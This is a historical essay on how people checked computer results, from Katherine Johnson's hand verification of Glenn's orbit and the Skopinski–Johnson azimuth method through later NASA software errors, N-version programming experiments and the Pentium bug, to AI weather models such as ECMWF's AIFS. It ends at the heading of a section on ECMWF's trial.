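Until 1958 Langley belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the agency that became NASA. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) traces Langley's human computers to a pool of five women in 1935. By 1946 the laboratory had trained about 400. They read pressures off photographs of wind-tunnel gauges, did the calculations with slide rules and desk calculators, and plotted the results. Somebody checked the figures and graphs before they went back to the engineers. Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA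 computer* (2017) quotes an internal memo in which the engineers admitted that the women worked "more rapidly and accurately than they could."

Langley acquired a Bell computer in 1947, and a group of human computers under Sara Bullock programmed it to solve equations for flight near the speed of sound. McLennan and Gainer call the machine electronic, but it was probably a relay computer like Aberdeen's. Other human computers also became programmers, including Dorothy Vaughan, who became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN, according to Scientific American's *The Story of NASA's Real "Hidden Figures"*. Vaughan ran the segregated section of black women computers where Johnson started in the summer of 1953. According to NASA's *Katherine G. Johnson*, Johnson was there for only two weeks before Vaughan sent her to the Flight Research Division, where she analysed data from test flights.

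The clearest first-hand account of people recomputing a machine's output comes from Ames, another NACA laboratory, in California. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Human Computers* (2005), Marcelline Smith recalls being hired in January 1950 to do "desk checks" on Ames's first analog computer. The machine solved differential equations, mostly for missile flight paths, and drew most of its results as curves. Smith solved the same equations step by step on a ten-digit Friden desk calculator. She might need only one cycle to tell whether the machine was "close enough to right". A short check could catch a wrongly set dial, which would usually distort the curve from the start, but it could miss a slow drift in the electronics, which might not show up until later.

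Smith also remembered Harvard Lomax, an Ames researcher who liked to do his own calculations, catching a mistake in one of her programs. He had spent two days on a formula before finding that he had set it up wrongly. Smith programmed the formula in FORTRAN, but when she gave him the result, he told her it was wrong. She had swapped a plus sign and a minus sign. She corrected the error and ran the program again, all within about half an hour. Lomax could presumably recognise a wrong answer because he had worked with the formula for so long.

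There is less evidence from Langley. In What Matters' *Katherine Johnson*, a 2011 television programme, a speaker recalls that many people there distrusted the first electronic computers and wanted a mathematician to "check behind the computer". This suggests that the practice was common, but doesn't show how often engineers followed it or which calculations they thought were worth checking. Few of Langley's human computers were credited as authors, so published reports contain little record of most of their work.

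### Aiming at a point three orbits ahead

To bring a satellite down in a chosen area, controllers have to start its re-entry over a particular point on the Earth. In *Determination of Azimuth Angle at Burnout for Placing a Satellite*, Skopinski and Johnson (1960) showed how to choose a launch direction that would take the satellite over that point after a given number of orbits. The azimuth is the compass angle, measured clockwise from north, and burnout is the moment when the last rocket engine stops and the satellite begins to coast.

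In their first example, burnout is at 28.50° N, 279.45° E, near Cape Canaveral in Florida. They measured longitude eastward from Greenwich, from 0° to 360°. The target is at 34.00° N, 241.00° E, near the coast of southern California. The satellite starts 120 nautical miles up, takes 91.585 minutes for each orbit, and has to pass over the target after completing three orbits.

While the satellite orbits, the Earth turns beneath it. Skopinski and Johnson took the Earth's rate of rotation as 0.25° a minute, so over three orbits of 91.585 minutes each it turns 3 × 91.585 × 0.25 = 68.689°. They therefore aimed at an imaginary target that far east of the real one, at 309.689° E. A satellite that passes over the imaginary target on its first orbit will pass over the real one three orbits later.

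The imaginary target is 30.239° east of burnout, but the Earth also turns during the few minutes the satellite needs to get there. The two main equations are

Δλ = 30.239 + 0.25t

cos Δθ = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ

Here t is the flight time in minutes, Δλ is the longitude the satellite must cover, Δθ is the angle it travels along its orbit, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of burnout and target. Finding Δλ required t, but finding t required Δθ, which depends on Δλ. The solution was to guess a value and repeat the calculation until the figures stopped changing, as Moulton's human computers had done for each step of a shell's flight.

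For the first guess, they assumed that the satellite would take 30.239/360 of an orbit to cover 30.239° of longitude, which gives 7.693 minutes. The Earth turns 1.923° in that time, so Δλ is 32.162° and Δθ is 27.92°. On this orbit, the satellite covers 27.92° in 6.860 minutes, so the first guess was too long.

Before the second round, they allowed for the bulge at the Earth's equator. Over the whole flight, the bulge turns the plane of the orbit 1.340° to the west, but it also shifts the satellite forward along its path. Together these effects move the satellite 1.028° east and 0.086° north. They subtracted these amounts from the target's position and aimed at the corrected point.

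| Round | Target | Time assumed (minutes) | Δλ | Δθ | Time obtained (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.00° N, 241.00° E | 7.693 | 32.162° | 27.92° | 6.860 |
| 2 | 33.914° N, 239.972° E | 6.860 | 30.926° | 26.897° | 6.603 |
| 3 | 33.914° N, 239.972° E | 6.603 | 30.862° | 26.840° | 6.594 |
| 4 | 33.914° N, 239.972° E | 6.594 | 30.859° | 26.837° | 6.594 |

The azimuth ψ then follows from sin ψ = sin Δλ cos φ₂ / sin Δθ. The figures from the last round give 70.541°, roughly east-north-east. Those from the first round would have given 70.468°.

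NASA's biography of Johnson says that a desk calculator could solve equations of this kind. *Hidden Figures Storyboard Project*, a student's page on Storyboard That, quotes Margot Lee Shetterly's 2016 book about Langley's black women mathematicians as saying that the sample orbits were worked by hand. The note's figures fit that account, since several of its constants have ten digits, the capacity of Smith's Friden at Ames. One is 22,081,775.58 feet, for half the length of the orbit. Wolfram's *Hidden Figures* repeated the procedure with modern software, and it again converged within a few rounds.

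### An IBM 704 checks the hand method

Skopinski and Johnson then had their azimuth tested on an IBM 704. Its program calculated the satellite's motion in three dimensions around a flattened, rotating Earth, starting from the same speed, height and angle of climb at burnout. Because the program used a different method, a wrong formula in the note or a slip on the desk calculator would have made the satellite in the 704's calculation miss its intended position.

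By the hand method, the satellite should have been over the target 281.316 minutes after burnout. The 704 calculated that the satellite would be at 33.98° N, 240.62° E at that time, 18.6 nautical miles west of the target, and would reach the target 0.082 minutes (about five seconds) later. The authors considered this good agreement. Leaving out the correction for the Earth's bulge would have shifted the calculated position by about 51 miles.

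About half the gap could come from rounding the Earth's rotation rate to 0.25° a minute. At that rate the Earth would turn once in exactly 24 hours, but measured against the stars it takes about four minutes less. The note gives the more precise rate as 0.25068° a minute. Over 281 minutes, the difference grows to 0.19° of longitude, or 9.5 nautical miles at the target's latitude. If the 704 program used the more precise rate, the ground would have turned that much further east under the satellite, leaving the satellite further west of its target.

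Part of the rest may come from a slip in the note. Three orbits of 91.585 minutes plus the final 6.594 minutes make 281.349 minutes, but the note gives 281.316. In the missing two seconds the satellite would move about 7.6 nautical miles east, towards the target. Together with the rounded rotation rate, that would explain about 17 of the 18.6 miles. The note doesn't explain the shorter time, which could be a mistake in addition or a figure left over from a previous draft.

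The second example is harder to explain. The satellite launches westward from 34.00° N, 241.00° E towards a target at 20.00° N, 320.00° E. The hand method gave an azimuth of 198.721° and a time of 335.608 minutes, and the time agrees with the sum of its parts. At that time, the 704 put the satellite 52.2 nautical miles from the target. The text describes this point as west of the target, but the printed coordinates, 20.63° N, 320.67° E, are to the north-east. Using the fuller rotation rate moves the satellite west, so it cannot account for an error to the east. The paper still describes the results as "very good agreement", without stating how large a difference would have been a concern.

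Both calculations assumed, without testing it, that a rocket could deliver the satellite at about 25,761 feet per second. One extra foot per second would lengthen each orbit by about 0.011 minutes, so after three orbits the satellite would be two seconds late and seven or eight nautical miles behind. An error of three feet per second would matter more than the disagreement between the hand method and the 704 in the first example.

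### Johnson's check for Glenn

Johnson told the story of Glenn's request several times, and Glenn's words varied. In NASA's biography, he asks the engineers to "get the girl" to run the numbers and adds, "If she says they're good, then I'm ready to go." In the 2011 television interview, he says he will accept the computer's answer if she says it is right. In AARP's *NASA Pioneer Katherine Johnson Q&A* (2018), he asks, "What did the girl get?" In each version, Glenn wanted Johnson's figures to agree with the computer's.

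According to NASA's biography, Johnson used a mechanical desk calculator to run the same numbers through the same equations that the programmers had given the computers. In The World's *These black women were the mathematicians behind American spaceflight* (2016), Shetterly calls this check an item on the mission's checklist. Shetterly writes in her book, quoted on the student page, that Johnson "worked through every minute of a three-orbit mission".

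If "every minute" is literal, Johnson had to calculate about 270 positions. Shetterly writes that the work took a day and a half, while Ted Melfi, who directed the film *Hidden Figures*, says three days. At eight hours a day, she would have had between two and a half and five and a half minutes for each position. A practised human computer might just manage this with equations like those in the 1960 note, which involve finding the satellite's angle on the ellipse, then its latitude and longitude, with help from printed tables. Following the capsule in three dimensions, as the 704 program did, would have taken much longer. So Johnson probably used something close to the note's equations, though this is a guess based on the time available.

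None of these accounts gives the number of digits Johnson used. In 2018 she said only that she had worked "several places past the decimal point". The 1960 note gives most of its angles to a thousandth of a degree, which is about a hundred metres on the ground. If she worked to the same precision for Glenn's flight, she calculated it far more precisely than anyone could control it. The extra digits still mattered for the comparison with the computer, because a small mistake in the program might affect only the last few.

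The date of the check is uncertain too. collectSPACE's *'Hidden Figures'* (2017) reports that Shetterly searched boxes of Project Mercury reports and computer printouts for a document that dated it but never found one. Her book places the check in the three days before launch, but Johnson told her that it happened "weeks before", and Johnson's account "sort of moved around a little" between interviews.

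The launch delays make the last-minute date less likely. NASA had hoped to fly before Christmas 1961, then set a date of 16 January. On 27 January Glenn lay in the capsule for nearly six hours before clouds ended the attempt. A fuel leak stopped another attempt on 1 February, and bad weather prevented launches on 14 and 16 February. If Johnson did the check only in the last three days before launch, Glenn had been ready to fly on 27 January without it. collectSPACE suggests that either Johnson did the check earlier than Shetterly's book says or the delays gave Glenn time to think of asking for it.

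The film turns all this into a single scene in which Glenn waits on the launch pad while Johnson does the calculation in 25 seconds and runs to Mission Control with the answer. In reality, Johnson was in Virginia on the day of the launch, and the flight controllers were at Cape Canaveral.

The missing document gives more reason to doubt the details than the event itself. Johnson had published a method for this kind of calculation, worked in a relevant part of Langley, and told the same basic story for years. But one person's memory is the main source for Glenn's words, so Scientific American's "reportedly" seems appropriate.

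### One planned orbit

Johnson's check would have been useful even if it found nothing. She worked from the equations, not from the program, so if a programmer had left out a term or reversed a sign, her positions would probably have differed from the computer's. She also had no part in operating the machines at Goddard, the NASA centre in Maryland that did most of the computing for the flight. The check took at most a few days of one person's time.

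The hand check could not reveal a mistake in the equations or their inputs. If Johnson and the programmers had both used the rounded value of 0.25° a minute for the Earth's rotation, their results would have agreed, but both would have been wrong by almost a fifth of a degree of longitude by the end of the third orbit. There is no evidence that this happened on Glenn's flight, but the same rounding helped to bring Gemini 5 down far from its target in 1965. Johnson knew the subject well enough that she might have noticed a bad equation, but she would have been less likely to notice it if the equations came from her own note.

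The calculation also followed one planned orbit, so it tested the instructions the program used for a normal flight, but probably not the ones for an engine that shut down early or an astronaut who had to come home after one orbit. Aberdeen's programmers had learned to write a separate test for every branch of a program. Nothing in the accounts of Johnson's check suggests that she did this for Mercury, and she would hardly have had time.

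During the flight, the computers' main job was to calculate the capsule's actual orbit from radar measurements of its position and predict where it would go next. Johnson could not check this work in advance because the measurements did not exist yet. She could not have checked it during the flight either, since her calculation took at least a day and a half and the flight lasted just under five hours. The match between her figures and the machine's was good evidence that one part of the program gave the right answers for one plan. collectSPACE overstates this when it writes that the match established that the computer was reliable.

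### Mercury's computers

A much larger group did the rest of the checking. Gass (1999) estimates that about 100 scientists, programmers and engineers worked on Mercury's real-time computing, and complains that histories of the project hardly mention it. IBM's *Project Mercury* describes how the company's engineers divided the work.

| Computer | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Two IBM 7090s | Goddard, Maryland | Calculating the capsule's position and orbit, and predicting where it would go |
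| IBM 709 | Bermuda | Following the launch and early orbit, and analysing local radar and other signals |
| IBM 7090 | Mission Control, Cape Canaveral | Processing radar data during launch, as an extra protection in emergencies |

If the two identical machines at Goddard did the same calculation, comparing their results could reveal machine faults, though not programming mistakes. However, IBM describes them as sharing the load, so it isn't clear how much work they duplicated.

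The Bermuda computer had data from its own radar. Soon after burnout, controllers had to decide whether the capsule was in a safe orbit or had to come down at once, so a second estimate from different measurements would have been valuable. If Goddard and Bermuda gave different orbits, at least one had bad data, a machine fault or a mistake in its program. Their agreement was better evidence than agreement between two machines using the same radar data.

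NASA and IBM also rehearsed with the whole system, first in a series of ground tests and then in flights without an astronaut, when the computers had to process real signals as they arrived. One flight carried a chimpanzee called Enos. The system that controlled the capsule's orientation failed, the data reached the controllers during the second orbit, and they brought Enos home early but safely. A hand calculation of the planned orbit could not have tested any of this. IBM's claim that its system "performed beautifully" comes from a company history, which is not an independent source, but the Enos flight did test the computers and controllers with a real fault.

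The people who ran the computers seem to have viewed the risk differently from those who depended on them. Arthur Cohen, who managed IBM's computing for Mercury, told Science 2.0, "I never thought in terms of failure." Shetterly writes in her biography of Johnson for NASA that the astronauts were wary of machines "prone to hiccups and blackouts". Johnson's check, done beforehand, could not protect Glenn from a temporary fault of that kind during the flight, but the additional computers could, at least if one of them was ready to take over.

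### A full stop instead of a comma

At least one orbit program from Mercury reportedly contained a mistake that nobody noticed for some time. Daniels (1996), in *ARIANE-5 Failure*, reproduces an account by Fred Webb, who worked at NASA in the summer of 1963. Webb shared an office with a man who was testing an orbit program that NASA had used during the Mercury flights. When he gave it test data with known answers, the results were close but not accurate enough. He checked the test data and looked for numerical problems in the method. After about two weeks, he found this line:

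`DO 10 I=1.10`

The programmer had meant to write `DO 10 I=1,10`, which tells the computer to repeat the instructions that follow, down to the line numbered 10, ten times, but had typed a full stop instead of the comma. FORTRAN ignored spaces and let programmers use variables without declaring them first, so the computer stored the number 1.10 under the name DO10I and carried out the instructions only once. The program was still valid FORTRAN, so the computer did not reject it. When Webb's office mate changed the full stop to a comma, the answers became accurate enough.

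The 1960 note shows how such a mistake could produce plausible results. Stopping after the second round would have given a time of 6.603 minutes instead of 6.594, a difference of about half a second, or two nautical miles. The satellite's orbit would still have looked sensible when plotted.

Webb was describing something that had happened to a colleague more than twenty years earlier. *Fortran bug Urban Legend* traces the published story to a 1989 issue of an online forum on computer risks. Others had already wrongly linked it to the loss of the Venus probe Mariner 1. Webb's technical explanation is convincing, because FORTRAN did treat such a line that way, but the history is less clear. Webb thought the answers had been good enough for the suborbital flights of 1961 and that the problem appeared when NASA wanted more accuracy for later orbital flights. But Glenn and others had already orbited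 by the summer of 1963, and nothing connects this program with the one whose results Johnson checked.

If it was the same program, she could easily have missed the error. Her figures and the machine's might have agreed to within a mile or two, a difference that anyone concerned with Glenn's safety could reasonably have accepted. To expose the mistake, she would have had to repeat her calculation more times than the machine had, and then compare the last digits. Webb's office mate could check against known answers, much like the sample runs that Aberdeen required, but he also refused to accept a result that was nearly right.

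## What replaced the hand check after 1962

Katherine Johnson needed at least a day and a half to check Glenn's flight, which lasted less than five hours. In August 1965 the astronauts Gordon Cooper and Charles Conrad spent nearly eight days, or about 11,450 minutes, in orbit in Gemini 5. If Johnson calculated a position for every minute of Glenn's flight, doing the same for Gemini 5 would have taken her between 64 and 127 working days. Her results would also have described a different flight from the one the crew flew. NASA's *The Covered Wagon* recounts that low pressure in the oxygen supply to the fuel cells made the crew switch off most of their electrical equipment within hours of launch, and that controllers planned much of the remaining flight while it was under way.

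As hardware became more reliable, more of the remaining errors lay in programs and in specifications, the documents that set out what a program should do. People could still check a few cases by hand, but those checks could easily miss such errors.

### A missing bar and eight missing days

NASA launched Mariner 1 towards Venus on 22 July 1962, five months after Glenn's flight. The rocket veered off course and a safety officer destroyed it 294.5 seconds after launch. According to NASA, an antenna on the booster had lost contact with the ground, a known problem that usually corrected itself. The rocket should have continued on a programmed path until contact returned, but the guidance program contained a mistake, a missing bar over the symbol R in an equation.

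The bar indicated an average. According to Vice's *Sometimes a Typo Means You Need to Blow Up Your Spacecraft*, the full symbol stood for the smoothed rate of change of a radius. Suppose the planned rate is 100 metres per second and four readings give 100, 104, 97 and 99. Their average is 100, so a program that smooths the readings makes no correction. Without smoothing, the program responds to errors of 4, −3 and −1 and steers the rocket back and forth unnecessarily.

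The review board that investigated the loss blamed a missing hyphen in the coded instructions of a data-editing program, and a *New York Times* headline made the hyphen famous. NASA now says the missing symbol was an overbar, not a hyphen. Both descriptions could refer to the same small horizontal line, though that is a guess.

A sample run could easily have missed this mistake. Averaging identical readings doesn't change them, so a test with constant data would have given the right answer with or without the bar. The programmers needed test readings that varied as much as real ones.

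Gemini 5 landed 130 kilometres short of its target, according to NASA's history, or about 165 kilometres by an estimate made at the time. The Earth turns 360.98 degrees a day relative to the stars, but according to the NASA history, someone left off the decimals and gave the computer 360. That is the same rate as the 0.25 degrees a minute in Skopinski and Johnson's 1960 note.

Engineers who examined the miss in 1965 found a slightly different mistake. The program at mission control in Houston calculated which way the Earth was facing by multiplying the correct rotation rate by the time since midnight before the launch. But it left the whole days out of the time for the retrorocket firing. The Earth makes eight complete turns plus 7.89 degrees in eight days, so the program was off by 7.89 degrees. Using 360 degrees per day throughout would have produced an error of 8.40 degrees, because 8.52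 days had passed since that midnight. The recorded error was 7.89 degrees, which supports the engineers' version. Carley, Schulze and colleagues, in *Guidance, Control, and Propulsion Systems*, also blame an incorrect quantity sent from the ground. The two mistakes have almost the same effect, since both treat each whole day as exactly 360 degrees.

The figures sent to the spacecraft put it 7.89 degrees too far east, or about 760 kilometres at the latitude of the landing, so it seemed likely to overshoot. To increase the drag, Cooper tilted the spacecraft to 90 degrees instead of the planned 53, and the load on the crew rose from 2½ to 7½ times normal gravity. The crew then realised that the reading was wrong and stopped following it, so they landed closer to the target than they would have otherwise.

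Mission control had a standby computer running alongside the main one. If both made this calculation with the same program, their results would have agreed exactly and both would have been wrong. The two machines were so alike that when an operator entered an illegal code on 23 August and the program failed to reject it, both were out of action for 11 minutes.

NASA had had little chance to notice the missing days on earlier flights. Gemini 3 lasted about five hours, so there were no whole days to leave out. Gemini 4 lasted four days but returned without computer guidance because its onboard computer had stopped working properly. After Gemini 5, NASA planned to use a separate computer to calculate where the spacecraft would land, based on its actual path and the figures intended for it. That check could reveal an error of 760 kilometres even if every machine at mission control gave the same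 answer.

### Testing Apollo's programs on a simulated spacecraft

The program in Gemini's onboard computer had gone through a longer series of checks. Carley and colleagues describe how engineers turned NASA's specification into equations and wrote a first version for an IBM 7090 to check the logic and the size of the numbers. They then coded the equations for the spacecraft's computer and ran that code on the 7090, using a program that imitated the smaller machine. Comparing the two versions on the same cases could reveal rounding errors, truncation errors and numbers that grew too large. NASA also sent everyone an updated set of the equations each month, which prevented misunderstandings but meant that a mistake in the equations would reach both versions.

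For Apollo, MIT developed the guidance program, and NASA brought in a second contractor, the engineering company TRW Systems, to test it separately. TRW's *Independent Flight Software Validation Test Results for Mission AS-204A* (1966) covers the program for the mission later known as Apollo 1.

TRW's engineers tested the Apollo guidance program without writing a second one. They ran it on a simulator, one part of which reproduced the Apollo computer bit by bit while another calculated how the spacecraft would move. The program received simulated measurements and issued steering commands, and the simulator calculated their effect. The engineers could compare the program's estimate of the spacecraft's position with its position in the simulator. They first ran a normal return to Earth and then changed the conditions.

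| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Path close to the expected one, with a peak load of 4.68 g |
| Target moved so that re-entry took 100 seconds longer | Reached the target, with a peak of 6.54 g |
| Target moved out of reach, so that the spacecraft would overshoot | Missed the target, with a peak of 11.92 g, about 2 g over the limit |
| Centre of gravity much further off centre | Almost the same path, but fuel use up by 400 per cent |
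| Engine set 5 degrees off its proper direction | Wrong by 54,400 feet and 66 feet per second at the start of re-entry |

These tests covered emergencies that a hand check of one planned orbit could not. The engineers also deliberately triggered several alarms, for example by requesting an engine firing with too little time to prepare for it. Still, they tested only about a third of the mission's flight programs.

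The simulator had mistakes of its own. TRW had to replace an earlier set of results because of "several significant errors" in it, and the December report still contained errors. One part of the simulated autopilot used the wrong units and another had faulty logic. These mistakes made the fuel figures unreliable in every run, including the 400 per cent in the table. TRW also compared its normal run with one from MIT, but the two started from different positions and speeds, so only some of the figures were comparable. When a checking program and the program it checks give different results, someone has to find out which is wrong, and TRW's engineers spent much of their effort on problems in the simulator.

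### Four matching computers and a fifth

The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, combined duplicate machines with a second program. During launch and landing, four identical computers ran the same software. They read the same sensors, calculated the same commands and compared results many times a second. If one computer's results differed from the others', the crew could identify it and switch it off. Three correct commands could overpower a wrong one at the devices that moved the control surfaces, so a single faulty computer could not take the Shuttle off course.

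A mistake in the shared software would have affected all four computers at once. A fifth computer therefore carried a smaller program, written separately by another company, that could take the Shuttle to orbit or bring it home. An astronaut had to press a button to give it control, and no crew ever needed to in flight. Both companies worked from NASA's requirements, so the fifth computer gave less protection against a mistake in the requirements.

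The extra program also added a new way to fail. On 10 April 1981 NASA called off the first Shuttle launch because the fifth computer could not synchronise with the other four. Those four were synchronised with each other, but a small timing error had occurred when they started up. The error had roughly a one in 67 chance of appearing at each start, so testers could run the system many times without seeing it. NASA restarted the computers and launched two days later.

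### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, which runs N separately written versions of a program on the same input and accepts the answer that most of them give. Engineers hoped that separate programmers would make different mistakes. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case only once in a million.

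In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor, which involved checking conditions such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

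Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per case, or 241 million in all, and any wrong result counted as a failure. A person checking one result a minute, eight hours a day, would have needed about 2,000 years to check one program's results. Instead, the researchers compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They would have missed an error common to all 28, but such an error would only have strengthened their conclusion.

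The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. The effect was uneven across pairs made up of one program from Virginia and one from Irvine.

| Programs | Failures of each | Expected together if independent | Observed together |
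|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 7 and 22 | 71 and 9,656 | 0.7 | 0 |

Program 20 never gave a fully correct set of results when program 8 failed. Program 22 was the least reliable, but it would have exposed all of program 7's failures.

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. Some of the faults found in only one program were slips, such as typing y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were usually subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes when the angle is near zero. The cosine of 0° is 1 and that of 0.1° is 0.9999985, so a program working to limited precision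 can treat the two angles as equal. More than one student, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180° as well as 0°.

Lardner's human computers seem to have made mistakes at the same carries, and the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment likewise made mistakes at the same hard places. When the researchers asked which parts had been most difficult, the students gave "surprisingly similar" answers. The specification probably did not cause the mistakes, because the researchers had already corrected it after problems in an earlier experiment.

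### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length, though Knight and Leveson chose the quotations.

Avizienis and colleagues argued that the students had followed a casual process and that careful development would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, in which teams wrote six versions of a program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. The specification was 64 pages long, while the interceptor's was six, and they thought the smaller problem gave programmers less room to differ.

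Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. The UCLA group had not published how often its programs failed together. Knight and Leveson also argued that the long specification made the programs less diverse because it prescribed which algorithms to use. This seems right, since the UCLA group, in its own report, blamed the specification for some of the similarity between the programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs in more detail.

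The critics also called 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not be enough for such software, but said the students had already done their own testing and the 200 cases only confirmed that a program was fit for the experiment. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. More testing might not have solved the problem, because in another study Leveson and Timothy Shimeall found that extensive testing of eight versions was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

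Joseph objected to the definition of failure because if two of three programs give different wrong answers, no wrong answer wins the vote, so the system at least doesn't act on one. The distinction matters when a system can safely stop, which an aircraft can't do in the middle of a landing. Swedish railway engineers, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The objection didn't change the experiment's outcome, which was the same in a new count that compared the 241 results one by one.

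*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported a later NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 cases, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. Knight and Kelly were both co-authors, so the conclusion came from both sides of the dispute.

Even so, voting helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In a million cases, a single program failed about 700 times on average, and a group of three using a majority vote failed about 40 times. If the 27 programs had failed at the same rates but independently, a group of three would have failed only about once. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on the method in critical systems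 when the safety calculation assumed independence, but they did not claim that it was useless.

Aviation regulators wanted the most critical systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even very large tests cannot justify the assumption of independence at that level of reliability.

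The method was also expensive, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models can now write programs cheaply. Lower costs make more versions practical but don't make them fail independently.

### A wrong answer from a new chip

Computers still had hardware faults, and comparing results from different machines could reveal them. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. He ran the calculation on several personal computers and checked the results against one another. In June he noticed that a new machine with Intel's Pentium processor disagreed with the others. He spent months ruling out his own program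 and other parts of the computer before he blamed the chip. He told other people about the fault in October.

The Pentium divided numbers with the help of a built-in table, and five entries that should have held a value contained zero. Most divisions never used those entries. When one did, the error could be large enough to see on a pocket calculator:

| | Correct | Faulty Pentium |
|---|---|---|
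| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | 1.33382 | 1.33374 |
| The quotient multiplied by 3,145,727 | 4,195,835 | 4,195,579 |

Multiplying the quotient by the divisor, as D. F. Ferguson did after each division in his calculation of π, exposes the Pentium's division error at once. Repeating the division on the same chip, or on another faulty Pentium, would give the same wrong answer. Two separately written programs could also agree on the wrong answer if both relied on the chip to divide. Thomas Nicely found the fault because some of his machines had a different processor. In December 1994 Intel offered to replace the chip for anyone who asked.

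### Scoring the evidence for a simulation

A simulation can mislead its users even when the program and the machine work correctly. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the Space Shuttle Columbia during launch. While the Shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage to its heat-resistant tiles with a model called Crater. The tests behind the model had used pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit Columbia. The model predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew that the model usually overestimated damage. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

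A NASA team that reviewed the lessons of the accident recommended a common standard for models and simulations, which NASA issued in permanent form in 2008 as NASA-STD-7009. Under the standard, people who present a result explain how far others can rely on it. The 2008 version used a scale of 0 to 4 for each of eight factors.

| Factor | What the score covers |
|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the program correctly carries out the model |
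| Validation | How well the results agree with measurements |
| Input pedigree | Where the input values came from |
| Results uncertainty | How well the analysts have estimated the possible error |
| Results robustness | How much the results change when the inputs or assumptions do |
| Use history | How successfully people have used the model for similar purposes |
| Management | How well the organisation controls changes to the model |
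| People qualifications | The training and experience of those who built and used it |

Checks such as hand-worked samples, repeated runs and separately written programs count mainly towards verification. Crater could have scored well on verification but poorly on validation, because nobody had compared its predictions with measurements for such a large piece of foam. NASA revised the standard in 2016 to give a separate score to the data used to build a model, and revised it again in 2024 as NASA-STD-7009B, the current version.

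## AI weather models beside physical models, 2022–2026

Verification, as NASA's standard defines it, is hard to apply to the AI weather models that companies and weather services have produced since 2022. These models learn from past weather how one map turns into the next, so there is no set of equations to check the program against. Services can still compare the forecasts with the weather. They have been running AI models beside their established physical models, which compute forecasts by stepping equations forward in time, much as the American services ran computer forecasts beside the established manual ones in 1955.

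### How a model learns to forecast

AI weather models learn from analyses. An analysis is a weather service's best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. The service makes it by using new observations to correct a short forecast from its physical model. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a set of hourly analyses going back to 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced ERA5 by reprocessing decades of old observations with a single version of its physical model.

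ECMWF's own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), takes in two analyses six hours apart and estimates the state of the atmosphere six hours after the second. Before training, its output is meaningless. The training program compares the output with the analysis for that time, averages the squares of the errors, and slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers to reduce that average. It repeats this with decades of weather. The first operational version was trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, according to *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* by Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan. The developers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the analyses behind ECMWF's daily forecasts from 2016 to 2022.

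To make a forecast, the AIFS starts from the latest analyses, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as the start of the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. ENIAC's forecasts also advanced in steps, but ENIAC calculated each step from a rule about vorticity, while the AIFS does so by multiplying and adding, using learned numbers. ECMWF (2025) estimated that the AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy than a physical model.

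An AI model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, so it can miss extremes. Suppose weather like today's leads to 36, 38 or 40 °C next Tuesday, each equally often. A forecast of 38 has an average squared error of 2.67 and a forecast of 40 has one of 6.67, so the model learns to forecast 38. If the local record is 39, the model won't forecast a new record, even though the chance of one is one in three. A single run of a good physical model produces one of the possible outcomes, so it forecasts 40 about as often as 40 happens. Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together should give each outcome roughly its true probability. Physical models have produced ensembles for more than thirty years.

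### ECMWF's trial

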